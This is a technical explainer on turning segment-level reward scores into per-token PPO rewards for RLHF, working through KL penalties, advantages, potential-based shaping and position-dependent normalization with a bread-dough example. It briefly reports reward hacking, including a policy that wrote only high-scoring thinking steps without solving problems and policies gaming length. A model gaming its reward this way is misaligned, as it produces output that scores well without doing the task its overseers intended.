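# Turning segment rewards into per-token PPO training signals

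## What PPO needs: a reward for every token

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its responses, rather than on texts for it to imitate. People pick the better of two responses, over many pairs. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. In classical RLHF, that algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) first tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

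A reward model usually gives a response a single score. A segment-level reward model scores each phrase or sentence, which gives more information about where the response went right or wrong. But PPO needs a reward for every token, the words and word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. An implementation therefore has to convert a few dozen segment scores into several hundred token rewards, and how it does this determines which tokens get credit.

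### Sampling, advantages and the clipped update

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the transition is deterministic, since choosing a token just appends it to the text. The only randomness after the prompt comes from the policy's sampling.

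Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the policy answers "Well, yeast eats sugar and releases gas that lifts dough." If each word and punctuation mark is one token (real tokenizers split text less neatly and add an end marker), the response has 12 tokens, and PPO treats it as a sequence of 12 actions.

Training goes in rounds. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the trainer computes an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point. Gradient steps then raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower the probability of tokens with negative ones. After a few passes over the batch, the trainer discards the responses and samples new ones from the updated policy. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*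 (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 responses per round, one for each prompt, each up to 1,024 tokens long.

Reusing a batch for several steps saves sampling, which is expensive, but it has a known danger. The advantages describe the policy that wrote the responses, and with every step the current policy drifts further from it. PPO handles this by tracking, for each token, the ratio between its probability now and its probability when the policy sampled it:

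$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

It then maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. (Schulman and colleagues write $r_t$ for the ratio. Here $r_t$ means the reward.)

For a token with advantage +1, the objective grows with the ratio up to 1.2 and is flat beyond that, so the gradient stops raising the token's probability. With advantage −1, the objective is flat once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio has moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio has risen to 1.5, the objective is −1.5 rather than −1.2, and the gradient still lowers the probability.

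Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without any restraint on the policy updates and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2. Those experiments used small networks to move joints, so the result may not hold for text. Yin and colleagues used the same ε for language models of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters.

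The clip acts on the advantage, which is computed from the rewards, so it does not correct errors in the token rewards. PPO limits how fast the policy moves in a wrong direction but has no mechanism for detecting that the direction is wrong.

### The standard reward: one score at the end, a small charge everywhere

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model scores the whole response, and that score goes on the final token. All the other tokens get zero from the reward model. Many papers call this response-level reward the bandit reward, after the bandit problems of decision theory, in which an agent takes one action and receives one reward.

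Every token also carries a second term. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that does nothing but chase its scores tends to find text that scores well and reads badly, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual defence is to keep the policy near a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which the reinforcement learning started. With $R$ for the response-level reward and $N$ for the number of tokens, the standard per-token reward is

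$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t < N \\[2ex] R - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t = N \end{cases}$$

According to Zhong and colleagues, open-source PPO implementations such as OpenRLHF and TRL use this form. The second term is called the KL penalty because its average over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight β sets the size of the penalty.

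Suppose β = 0.01 and the policy gives "yeast" a probability of 0.30, while the reference model gives it 0.20. The log-ratio is log 1.5, about 0.405, so the token's reward is about −0.004. If the policy had given it 0.10 instead, the log-ratio would be −0.693 and the reward about +0.007. The penalty can therefore lower or raise the reward on a single token, but in expectation under the policy it never raises it.

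Training now uses two older versions of the policy, which are easy to confuse. The clipping ratio uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, a snapshot the trainer takes at the start of each round, to limit the size of each update. The KL penalty uses the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which normally stays frozen for the whole run, to limit how far the policy moves from it over the run.

The KL penalty enters the reward as a plain number. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* that no gradient flows through it, so it affects the policy only through the advantages, as any other reward does. Some trainers, such as the one in *CDE* (2025), instead put the KL term in the loss function and give every token before the last a reward of exactly zero.

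Adding up the token rewards gives a useful check (this is arithmetic on the formula above). The log-ratios of the individual tokens sum to the log-ratio of the whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The total is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t = R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the full response. This is the quantity that RLHF sets out to maximize in the first place. Charging the penalty token by token leaves the undiscounted total alone and changes only when each part of it arrives. Segment rewards invite the same check, and not every way of placing them passes it.

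### From rewards to advantages

Getting from rewards to advantages takes three more definitions. The return from token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the response:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-t} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. At γ = 1 they count in full.

The value function $V(s_t)$, also called the critic, is a network that predicts the return from a given point in the text. It is trained alongside the policy to minimize the squared difference between each prediction and a target computed from the rewards that followed. For a finished response, the simplest target is the return $G_t$. Wu and colleagues instead use a discounted sum of rewards whose last term is an older copy of the value function's prediction at the final step. Both targets include the KL penalties along with the other rewards, so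 moving rewards to different tokens changes the values that the critic has to learn.

With the value function in place, each token has a prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts a return of 0.50 just before the token "gas" and 0.80 just after it, and the token's reward is −0.004. At γ = 1, the prediction error is −0.004 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.296. The error is positive because adding "gas" raised the predicted return, and it measures the improvement from that token alone. After the last token, there is no further reward to predict, so the next value is zero.

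A single prediction error is only as good as the value function behind it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up the errors of the later tokens as well, with weights that shrink with distance:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-t} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), and it gives the $A_t$ in the clipped objective. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. At λ = 1 the sum equals $G_t - V(s_t)$, the return minus the prediction, which is the form *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives for the advantage.

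PPO training uses four models, which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists as the policy, value, reward and reference models. The paper gives the need to coordinate them as one reason PPO is hard to train and scale. Methods such as GRPO and RLOO drop the value model and instead compare several responses to the same prompt. The overview *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists these methods with PPO as current options and notes that PPO requires a critic (the value model) for its token-level advantages. The critic adds work, but it also gives PPO a natural way to use rewards in the middle of a response.

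### Why one reward at the end is hard to learn from

Suppose the bread answer gets a response-level reward of 1, placed on the full stop. If we ignore the KL penalty and set γ = 1, the return from every token is 1. "Well" and "gas" get the same return, although "Well" is filler and "gas" is most of the explanation. If the sentence had ended with a falsehood and scored −1, all 12 returns would have been −1, including those of the good tokens.

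Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is a problem of noise more than of error. Over enough samples, responses with "gas" in that place will score better on average than responses without it, and the average will sort things out. But Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the length of the episode, because the effect of any one action is mixed up with the effects of all the actions before and after it. They also give a way to state the difficulty exactly. Their response function measures how much taking a particular action now changes the expected reward $l$ steps later:

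$$\chi(l; s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The (discounted) advantage is the sum of these effects over all $l$. With a single final reward, the first token of a 1,024-token response affects the learned reward only at $l$ = 1,023, so the estimator has to separate its effect from those of about a thousand other random choices.

An exact value function $V$ would solve this, because the prediction error at each token would be an unbiased estimate of that token's advantage, wherever the reward was placed. But $V$ has to be learned from the same returns, which provide only one informative number per response. Early in training, before $V$ assigns higher values to promising partial answers than to poor ones, its prediction errors do not identify the tokens that mattered.

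How much the sparse reward hurts PPO in practice is less settled than papers on dense rewards tend to suggest. Zhong and colleagues conclude that PPO needs token-level rewards because it was built for many-step problems, while the usual reward judges the whole response. They also cite Li and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues, who start from much the same mismatch but conclude that PPO is the wrong algorithm and that simpler methods in the style of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient algorithm, do better. PPO has also worked with the sparse reward, and was the default algorithm in the RLHF projects behind the early versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

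### What segment scores add

A segment-level reward model gives the trainer rewards before the response ends. Some systems split the text at punctuation. Wu and colleagues, for example, divide responses into sentences and then divide those at commas and semicolons. Others, such as Yin and colleagues' system, start a new segment wherever the reference model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution, rises above a cutoff.

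The cleanest evidence that the earlier rewards help comes from a detoxification experiment by Wu and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. One version got a single reward for the whole continuation. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score, so the two versions rewarded much the same thing and differed mainly in timing. The researchers took the most toxic of four samples for each prompt and averaged those scores over prompts. Toxicity was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, a rough inverse measure of fluency, was 11.75 with the single reward and 9.77 with sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. The continuations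 were at most 48 tokens long, which is short by current standards. Tuning also gave the two versions different values of β and λ, so timing was not quite the only difference.

Their second experiment, on long answers to factual questions, is harder to interpret. Human judges preferred the model with fine-grained rewards in 30.5% of comparisons and the model with an ordinary preference reward in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. But the fine-grained version used three reward models for three kinds of error, and these may have been more accurate than the preference model. The one for missing information picked the right response in 70.9% of pairs, against 57.2% for the preference model, though the two were tested on different kinds of comparisons.

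Denser rewards do not always work better. Yin and colleagues trained the same 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi3-mini Instruct, with reward models at four levels of detail and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses and the win rate is corrected for length. The corrected win rate was 27.05% with one reward per response, 25.56% with sentence rewards, 27.82% with token rewards and 31.05% with rewards for segments cut by entropy. They argue that a token is a poor unit to judge because it is often a fragment with no clear meaning of its own. That sounds plausible, but each policy also had its own reward model, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reward density from the effect of score quality.

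### A 12-token example and the decisions in order

The bread answer will serve as a running example. Its text and scores are invented, and small enough to work through by hand.

| Segment | Tokens | Text | Number of tokens | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Well, | 2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3–8 | yeast eats sugar and releases gas | 6 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 9–12 | that lifts dough. | 4 | 0.70 |

The opening and the ending have the same raw score, although the opening is a filler phrase and the ending finishes the explanation. The segments also differ in length by a factor of up to three. Both facts will affect the token rewards.

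A naive first conversion puts each raw score on the last token of its segment, leaves out the KL penalty and sets γ = 1. The return is then 2.76 for tokens 1 and 2, 2.06 for tokens 3 to 8, and 0.70 for tokens 9 to 12. With a single reward at the end, all 12 returns were equal. The token "that" no longer gets credit for the quality of the words before it, because a return excludes earlier rewards. Segment rewards shorten the delay between a token and its consequences but do not remove it. "Well" still gets credit for everything after it, so the value function remains necessary.

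This naive version skips most of the decisions. They have a natural order, because each step takes its numbers from the one before. Yin and colleagues score the segments, normalize the scores, divide them among the tokens, and only then hand the result to a standard PPO routine, which subtracts the KL penalty and computes advantages. Changing the order changes the result: scaling the rewards after the KL penalty is in, for example, would silently rescale β as well. Someone with a segment-level reward model and an ordinary PPO trainer has to settle the following:

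1. What a segment score measures: the segment alone, the response so far, or the change that the segment made.
2. How to centre and scale the scores, given that openings and endings may typically score differently.
3. Which tokens receive a segment's reward: the last one only, all of them in equal shares, or all of them in full.
4. How large β should be next to rewards that now arrive throughout the response.
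5. How to fit the value function to the new reward stream, and which γ and λ to use for the advantages.
6. Which tests would reveal a faulty conversion, and which comparison would show that the segment rewards improved the policy at all.

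## Establishing what a segment score measures

PPO maximizes the expected total of a response's token rewards. A segment-level reward model supplies the scores for this total, but adding them may not make sense. In the bread answer, the last segment, "that lifts dough," gets a score of 0.70. If the reward model scores each segment separately, that segment's reward is 0.70. If it scores all the text so far, the segment lowered the answer's score from 1.36 to 0.70, and its reward should be −0.66. The raw scores look the same either way, so whoever sets up the training has to find out what the reward model learned to predict.

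Published systems use three kinds of segment score: a judgment of each segment, the change in score from one prefix to the next (a prefix is the response up to some point), and a score learned from preferences between whole responses.

### Verdicts on each segment

Wu and colleagues' question-answering system has the simplest scores. One classifier checks each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and another checks each sentence for factual errors. Both return +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The trainer multiplies the first classifier's scores by 0.3 and the second's by 0.5. Each classifier's total over a response is therefore the number of segments without errors minus the number with errors, multiplied by that classifier's weight.

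Such a sum grows with length. Five sentences without a factual error score 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, while ten sentences with one error score (9 − 1) × 0.5 = 4. More generally, we can derive that an extra sentence adds 1 − 2q on average before weighting, where q is the chance that the classifier flags it. An extra sentence therefore raises the expected total whenever q is below one half.

Wu and colleagues report output lengths that fit this arithmetic. On their test set, the fact classifier found no error in 81.6% of the trained policy's sentences, and the relevance classifier found none in 51.3% of its sub-sentences. The average verdict was therefore about +0.63 for facts and +0.03 for relevance, so longer outputs raised the total fact reward but hardly raised the total relevance reward. Removing the fact reward made outputs 23% shorter, while removing the relevance reward made them 76% longer and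 led the policy to copy large parts of its source passages. Their explanation is that the relevance classifier penalizes background material, which is compatible with the arithmetic and probably part of the cause.

A reward for length can be harmless when the questions need long answers. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a harmful case, in which a policy was trained on reasoning problems with a reward model that scores each step. When the step rewards were summed, the policy learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, and stopped solving the problems. The paper replaces the sum with the minimum of the step rewards, because the range of a sum widens with the number of steps.

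*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) still sums the step rewards, but changes each reward to the step's own score minus the next step's score, with special handling at the end of the solution. The sum from any step before the last is then just that step's score plus the reward for a correct final answer, so extra steps can't accumulate credit. However, a step also gets no credit for improving the steps after it, except through the final answer.

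Wu and colleagues' classifiers take the whole answer as input when scoring each segment, so the fifth sentence can change the second sentence's score. A token's PPO return excludes earlier rewards, so the returns for the fifth sentence's tokens don't include that change. A reward model whose input stops at the end of the segment being scored avoids this problem.

### Differences between prefix scores

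Wu and colleagues' detoxification reward is a different kind of score because it measures a change, the drop in toxicity after each sentence. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) build a general reward model on the same idea in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. In a language model that reads left to right, the output at a sentence's last token reflects the prompt and all the sentences so far, so it can't score that sentence alone. They therefore subtract the output at the end of the previous sentence to get the change that the new sentence made.

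Write $R_k$ for the score of the prompt plus the first $k$ segments, $R_0$ for the score of the prompt alone and $T$ for the number of segments. The rewards and their sum are

$$d_k = R_k - R_{k-1}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{T} d_k = R_T - R_0$$

Every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The policy cannot change $R_0$, which depends only on the prompt, so what it maximizes is the score of the finished response. Ten more segments earn nothing in themselves. They pay only if the final score goes up, and cutting one sentence into three segments leaves the total alone. (A reward model that likes long responses will still reward length, because its final score does.)

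If the bread scores are prefix scores and $R_0$ is zero, the rewards are 0.70, 0.66 and −0.66, with a total of 0.70. Adding up the scores without subtracting gives 2.76, because it counts the opening's contribution three times and the middle's twice (3 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.66 − 0.66 = 2.76).

The formula also shows that both versions of the detoxification experiment had the same target. The sentence rewards added up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, and the single reward was 1 minus the final toxicity, so the two differed only by a constant.

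Before RLHF was used for chatbots, *RUDDER* (2018) trained a recurrent network to predict an episode's return and gave PPO the differences between successive predictions as rewards. It also tracked the error of the network's last prediction. This is a sensible check for anyone using differences, because the intermediate predictions cancel when the differences are summed, and the total depends mostly on the last one.

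### Potential-based shaping and its conditions

Reinforcement learning has a general theory of rewards like these. Shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn, and it can go badly wrong. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop, collecting them forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping is safe. Let Φ, the potential, be any function of the state. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, adding

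$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the same potential and gains nothing from the loop.

Prefix differences fit this form at γ = 1. Start from the ordinary reward, $R_T$ at the end and zero elsewhere, and add shaping whose potential is the score at the last completed segment boundary, with a potential of zero once the response is finished. Intermediate boundaries then earn $R_k - R_{k-1}$, and the final one earns $R_T + 0 - R_{T-1}$, which are exactly the difference rewards. The guarantee depends on several details:

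- The discount has to match. With γ below 1, plain differences leave a bonus of (1 − γ) times the current score at every token before the last, and the best policy may change.
- The differences have to replace the final reward. A trainer that keeps the final reward and adds the differences on top gets a total of $2R_T - R_0$, which has the same effect as halving the KL weight β.
- The score of a prefix may depend only on that prefix. A model that revises its score for the opening after reading the ending does not define a potential.

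Ng and colleagues also showed that potential-based shaping is the only additive kind guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. Text generation allows such assumptions, because the transitions are known and a response never returns to an earlier state. Segment rewards that aren't potential-based may therefore still be valid, but they need their own justification.

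The differences don't change the best policy, but they help training because the critic starts out poor. With an exact value function, they would lower the values by Φ and leave the advantages unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for several algorithms that learn the value of each action in each state. An agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose values start at the potential. The proof doesn't cover PPO with neural networks, but the intuition carries over. Good prefix scores give the trainer a head start on predicting how the response will turn out.

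Telescoping creates a difficulty for training the reward model itself. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the preferred response's total score above the other's. If that total is a plain sum of differences, all the intermediate scores cancel before they reach the loss, and training teaches the model nothing about them. Qiu and colleagues note that with equal weights their design collapses into an ordinary response-level model. They therefore give each sentence a learned attention weight $w_k$. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

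$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} w_k d_k = w_T R_T - w_1 R_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, R_k$$

so the intermediate scores survive wherever neighbouring weights differ. The exact shaping guarantee is gone, and since the weights depend on the full response, later text can again alter earlier rewards. Two useful properties remain. The weights come from a softmax and cannot add up to more than one, so a response does not gain simply by having more sentences. The policy also maximizes the same weighted sum that the reward model learned from, which is not true of every segment-level system.

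### Scores fitted to an average and then summed

Yin and colleagues train a segment-level reward model directly on preferences between whole responses. With $s_k$ for the score of segment $k$, their Bradley–Terry loss compares the averages of two responses,

$$e(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} s_k$$

They chose the average after seeing that preferred responses in their data had better material per segment, such as the key phrases that answer the question. They add that other datasets may need a different aggregate. However, PPO maximizes the sum of the same scores, which is $T$ times the average.

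If a response of 4 segments and another of 8 both have an average score of 0.5, they tie under the reward model's loss. Their sums are 2 and 4, so the longer response gets twice the reward in PPO. A worse response can even get a higher reward than a better one. Adding a fifth segment with a score of 0.1 to the shorter response lowers its average from 0.5 to 0.42 but raises its sum from 2 to 2.1.

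The loss also doesn't determine where zero lies. Adding the same constant to every segment score raises both averages in a pair by that constant, so their difference stays the same. The sum, however, rises by the constant times $T$. For example, subtracting 1 from the bread scores gives −0.30, 0.36 and −0.30, which fit the preference data exactly as well as before. But the sum falls from 2.76 to −0.24, and "Well," now lowers the policy's total reward instead of raising it. Whether PPO learns to ramble or to stop early can therefore depend on an arbitrary constant.

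Yin and colleagues normalize the scores before PPO, which removes most of this arbitrariness by centring them, though above-average segments still add up. Their results suggest that the remaining mismatch was tolerable. In a variant they call "Segment as Bandit", the same kind of reward model gave only the average segment score, as one reward for the whole response, so the reward model and the policy had the same target. That policy scored 27.15% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after length correction, compared with 31.05% for the policy trained on summed segment rewards, and its replies averaged 2,079 characters, compared with 2,257. The mismatch would be expected to make replies longer, but a difference this small could have other causes.

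PPO can also be made to follow the average. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) gives a version of PPO in which the critic predicts running statistics of the rewards (for an average, a sum and a count would do) and a final function turns them into a value. That means changing the trainer. A simpler route, derived here, is to change the rewards. Let $a_k$ be the average of the first $k$ segment scores, and give segment $k$ the change in this running average:

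$$a_k - a_{k-1} = \frac{s_k - a_{k-1}}{k}$$

with $a_0 = 0$. These rewards telescope to $e(x, y)$, the quantity that the reward model learned to compare, and each depends only on text already written. They also shrink as the response goes on, so late segments carry a weak signal. Yin and colleagues did not compare this option, and it would need testing.

The table shows how much depends on the reading of the same three bread scores.

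| Reading of the scores | "Well," | "yeast eats sugar and releases gas" | "that lifts dough." | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements, summed | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.70 | 2.76 |
| Prefix scores, turned into differences | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.70 |
| Fitted to the average, as changes in the running average | 0.70 | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.92 |

From here on, the bread example follows Yin and colleagues. The scores come from a model fitted to the average, and PPO sums them after they are normalized.

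### Running a whole-response model on segments

Good whole-response reward models are easy to download, but running one at the end of every segment was a poor substitute for segment-level training when Yin and colleagues tested it under the name "Bandit as Segment". The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 14.39% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.89% for the model it started from, 27.05% with one score per response, and 31.05% with the segment-trained reward model. Its average reply length also fell from the starting model's 1,473 characters to 691.

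At least two faults could explain this. Whole-response training uses only the output at the final token, so the outputs at other positions can be almost anything. Even if the output at the end of a segment is meaningful, it would be a prefix score, covering all the text up to that point, so summing these scores directly would count early text repeatedly. If the typical segment reward was negative, each further segment would lower the total, which would explain the short replies.

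An experiment by Qiu and colleagues helps separate the two faults. They also took segment rewards from a whole-response model, but used the differences between successive prefix scores, which removes the repeated counting. The policy trained with their sentence-level model beat the policy trained on these differences in 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% after length correction. It beat a policy that received the whole-response score once, at the end, in only 58.5%, or 51.4% after correction. The whole-response model was therefore more useful with one final reward than with differences. If the differences were unweighted, both versions had the same total reward up to a constant, so the damage must have come from noise in the intermediate rewards, since taking differences does not make a bad prefix score informative. Their training algorithm, a relative of REINFORCE, had no learned value function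 to reduce the effect of this noise.

### Making scores on unfinished text usable

It is not obvious what a score for half an answer should mean. "Well, yeast eats sugar" might continue into a good explanation or a false one. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, proposes that the score of a prefix should be the final score to be expected from it:

$$R(x, y_{\le i}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y) \mid x, y_{\le i}\big]$$

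where $y_{\le i}$ is the response up to token $i$. The average runs over possible continuations, so it depends on who does the continuing. A clumsy opening that a strong policy would rescue deserves a higher score under that policy than under a weak one. During reward model training, the continuations come from the preference dataset. During PPO they come from a policy that keeps changing.

Ordinary reward models fall far short of this ideal. Nikulkov tested seven, built on language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on picking the better of two responses given only the first half of each. They were right 48.0% to 60.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Given complete responses, the same models were right 83.9% to 93.5% of the time.

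His method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. With $v_i$ for the model's output at token $i$ and $N$ for the last token, they are

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{i<N} \big(v_i - \text{sg}[v_N]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i<N} \big(v_i - \text{sg}[v_{i+1}]\big)^2$$

The operator sg, for stop-gradient, treats its argument as a fixed target. The lookahead penalty pulls every intermediate output towards the final one. Because the penalty is squared, the output that minimizes it is the expected final output. For example, if half of the continuations of a prefix end at 1 and half at 0, the best output is 0.5. The smoothness penalty does the same, one token at a time. Both resemble standard losses for training a critic, which explains the paper's title.

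With these penalties, accuracy on half responses rose to between 57.6% and 88.9%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored lowest, and the two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached nearly 89%. Accuracy on full responses stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary models. The penalties have to stay small. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, full-response accuracy was 92.7% with a lookahead weight of 0.01 but 72.8% with a weight of 1. Nikulkov recommends the stop-gradient because, he says, accuracy falls faster without it, but in his tables for the lookahead penalty, accuracy falls more slowly without it at most weights.

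Coherent scores would suit segment rewards. If each prefix score equaled the expected final score, the average change in score over the next segment would be zero for any prefix. A segment would get no reward if it turned out as expected and a positive reward if it turned out better. By definition, the change would equal the segment's advantage under the policy that wrote the training data. One of Nikulkov's examples looks much like this. When the question asks for the capital of Italy, the words "It is" lower the score a little, and "Rome" then raises it sharply. He suggests reducing noise by summing token differences over sentences or steps, which would turn them into segment rewards.

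In practice the scores only approximate expectations. The remaining error correlates with the current score, which would not happen if the scores were exact expectations. The score also often jumps at the end-of-response token, because until then the answer could still go wrong. A difference reward would assign that jump to the last segment, regardless of its words. Accuracy on half responses depends on the data. It was 84.6% on one preference dataset but 66.1% on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, even for a model trained on those dialogues.

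Locating errors is even harder. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the wrong step in a mathematical solution, Nikulkov compared the scores at the two ends of each step. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical outcomes reached an average F1 score of 44.9 out of 100. The version trained on general preference data got 23.7, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps got 73.5. Step labels evidently carry information that outcome labels with smoothing do not recover.

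Nikulkov's PPO runs used only the final-token score as the reward and used the intermediate scores as the value function. He leaves dense rewards from these scores to future work, so no PPO result yet shows whether coherent prefix differences train a better policy than a single reward at the end.

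## Normalizing segment scores by position

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so one reward model's scores may average 7 and another's −4, even though both rank responses equally well. PPO's fixed settings, such as β, suit rewards of a certain size. According to Yin and colleagues, most open-source trainers therefore standardize the response-level reward before using it. The trainers score a calibration set, a fixed collection of responses such as the preference data, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then replace each new reward $R$ with $(R - \mu)/\sigma$.

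Normalizing rewards with a single mean μ and standard deviation σ is harmless when each response gets one reward. Subtracting the same μ from every reward doesn't change the best policy, and dividing by σ has the same effect on that policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by σ. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that PPO training followed much the same course with and without reward scaling.

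Segment scores are harder to normalize than whole-response scores. Typical scores differ between the start and the end of a response, so a single mean isn't right for every position. A response also has many segments, so the amounts the trainer subtracts from each segment's score add up over the response.

### Why a global mean punishes greetings

Yin and colleagues first normalized segment scores with one mean and one standard deviation, computed over all segment scores in the calibration set. The resulting policy was poor. In the responses they examined, the first segments were typically greetings and similar phrases, which say little about the question and tend to score low. Subtracting the global mean gave these phrases clearly negative rewards, so the policy learned to leave them out and became what they call an "impolite LM".

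Suppose a typical opening scores 0.45, a typical ending scores 1.00, and the global mean and standard deviation are 0.75 and 0.60. After normalization, the typical opening gets a reward of −0.50 and the typical ending gets +0.42. Some sampled responses avoid the −0.50 by skipping the opening greeting, and PPO makes those responses more likely. If every response began with a greeting, the negative reward would do little damage, because the critic would learn to expect it and the advantages would be close to zero.

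### Fitting a mean and a spread to each position

The remedy is to compare each segment with others from the same part of a response. Yin and colleagues define the normalized position of segment $t$ in a response of $T$ segments as $p = t/T$, so the last segment is always at $p = 1$. Before PPO starts, they fit the normalizer in four steps:

1. Sample 60,000 data points from Preference-700K, the collection of open preference datasets that also trained the reward model. Each has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.
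2. Split the responses into segments, score every segment and record its $p$.
3. For each value of $p$, compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores found there.
4. Fit two straight lines in $\log p$, one to the means and one to the standard deviations.

The fitted functions and the segment reward are

$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma, \qquad \tilde{s}_t = \frac{s_t - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}$$

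The logarithm makes the fitted mean and spread change quickly near the start of a response and slowly near the end. Moving from $p$ = 0.02 to 0.04 changes the mean as much as moving from 0.5 to 1. Since log 1 is zero, $b_\mu$ and $b_\sigma$ are the fitted mean and spread of last segments. A response-level reward treats the whole response as a single segment at $p = 1$, so the formula reduces to ordinary standardization.

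According to the main text, the coefficients have a closed form, but according to the appendix, they are fitted with scikit-learn's Huber regression, which needs an iterative solver. Huber regression squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Ordinary least squares does have a closed form, but a reimplementation that uses it may produce different coefficients.

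The paper describes a regression with one data point per position $p$ and mentions no weights. If responses have up to 100 segments, $p$ can take 3,044 different values. Every response contributes a score at $p = 1$, but only a response of exactly 97 segments contributes one at $p = 1/97$. Without weights, these two positions count equally in the regression. If only one response has 97 segments, the standard deviation at $p = 1/97$ is zero or undefined, and such zeros pull the fitted Std(p) down. Weighting each position by its number of scores would avoid the problem.

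The paper doesn't report its fitted coefficients, so the bread example uses invented ones: Mean(p) = 0.5 ln p + 1.0 and Std(p) = 0.1 ln p + 0.6.

| Segment | Score | p | Mean(p) | Std(p) | Segment reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well, | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| yeast eats sugar and releases gas | 1.36 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
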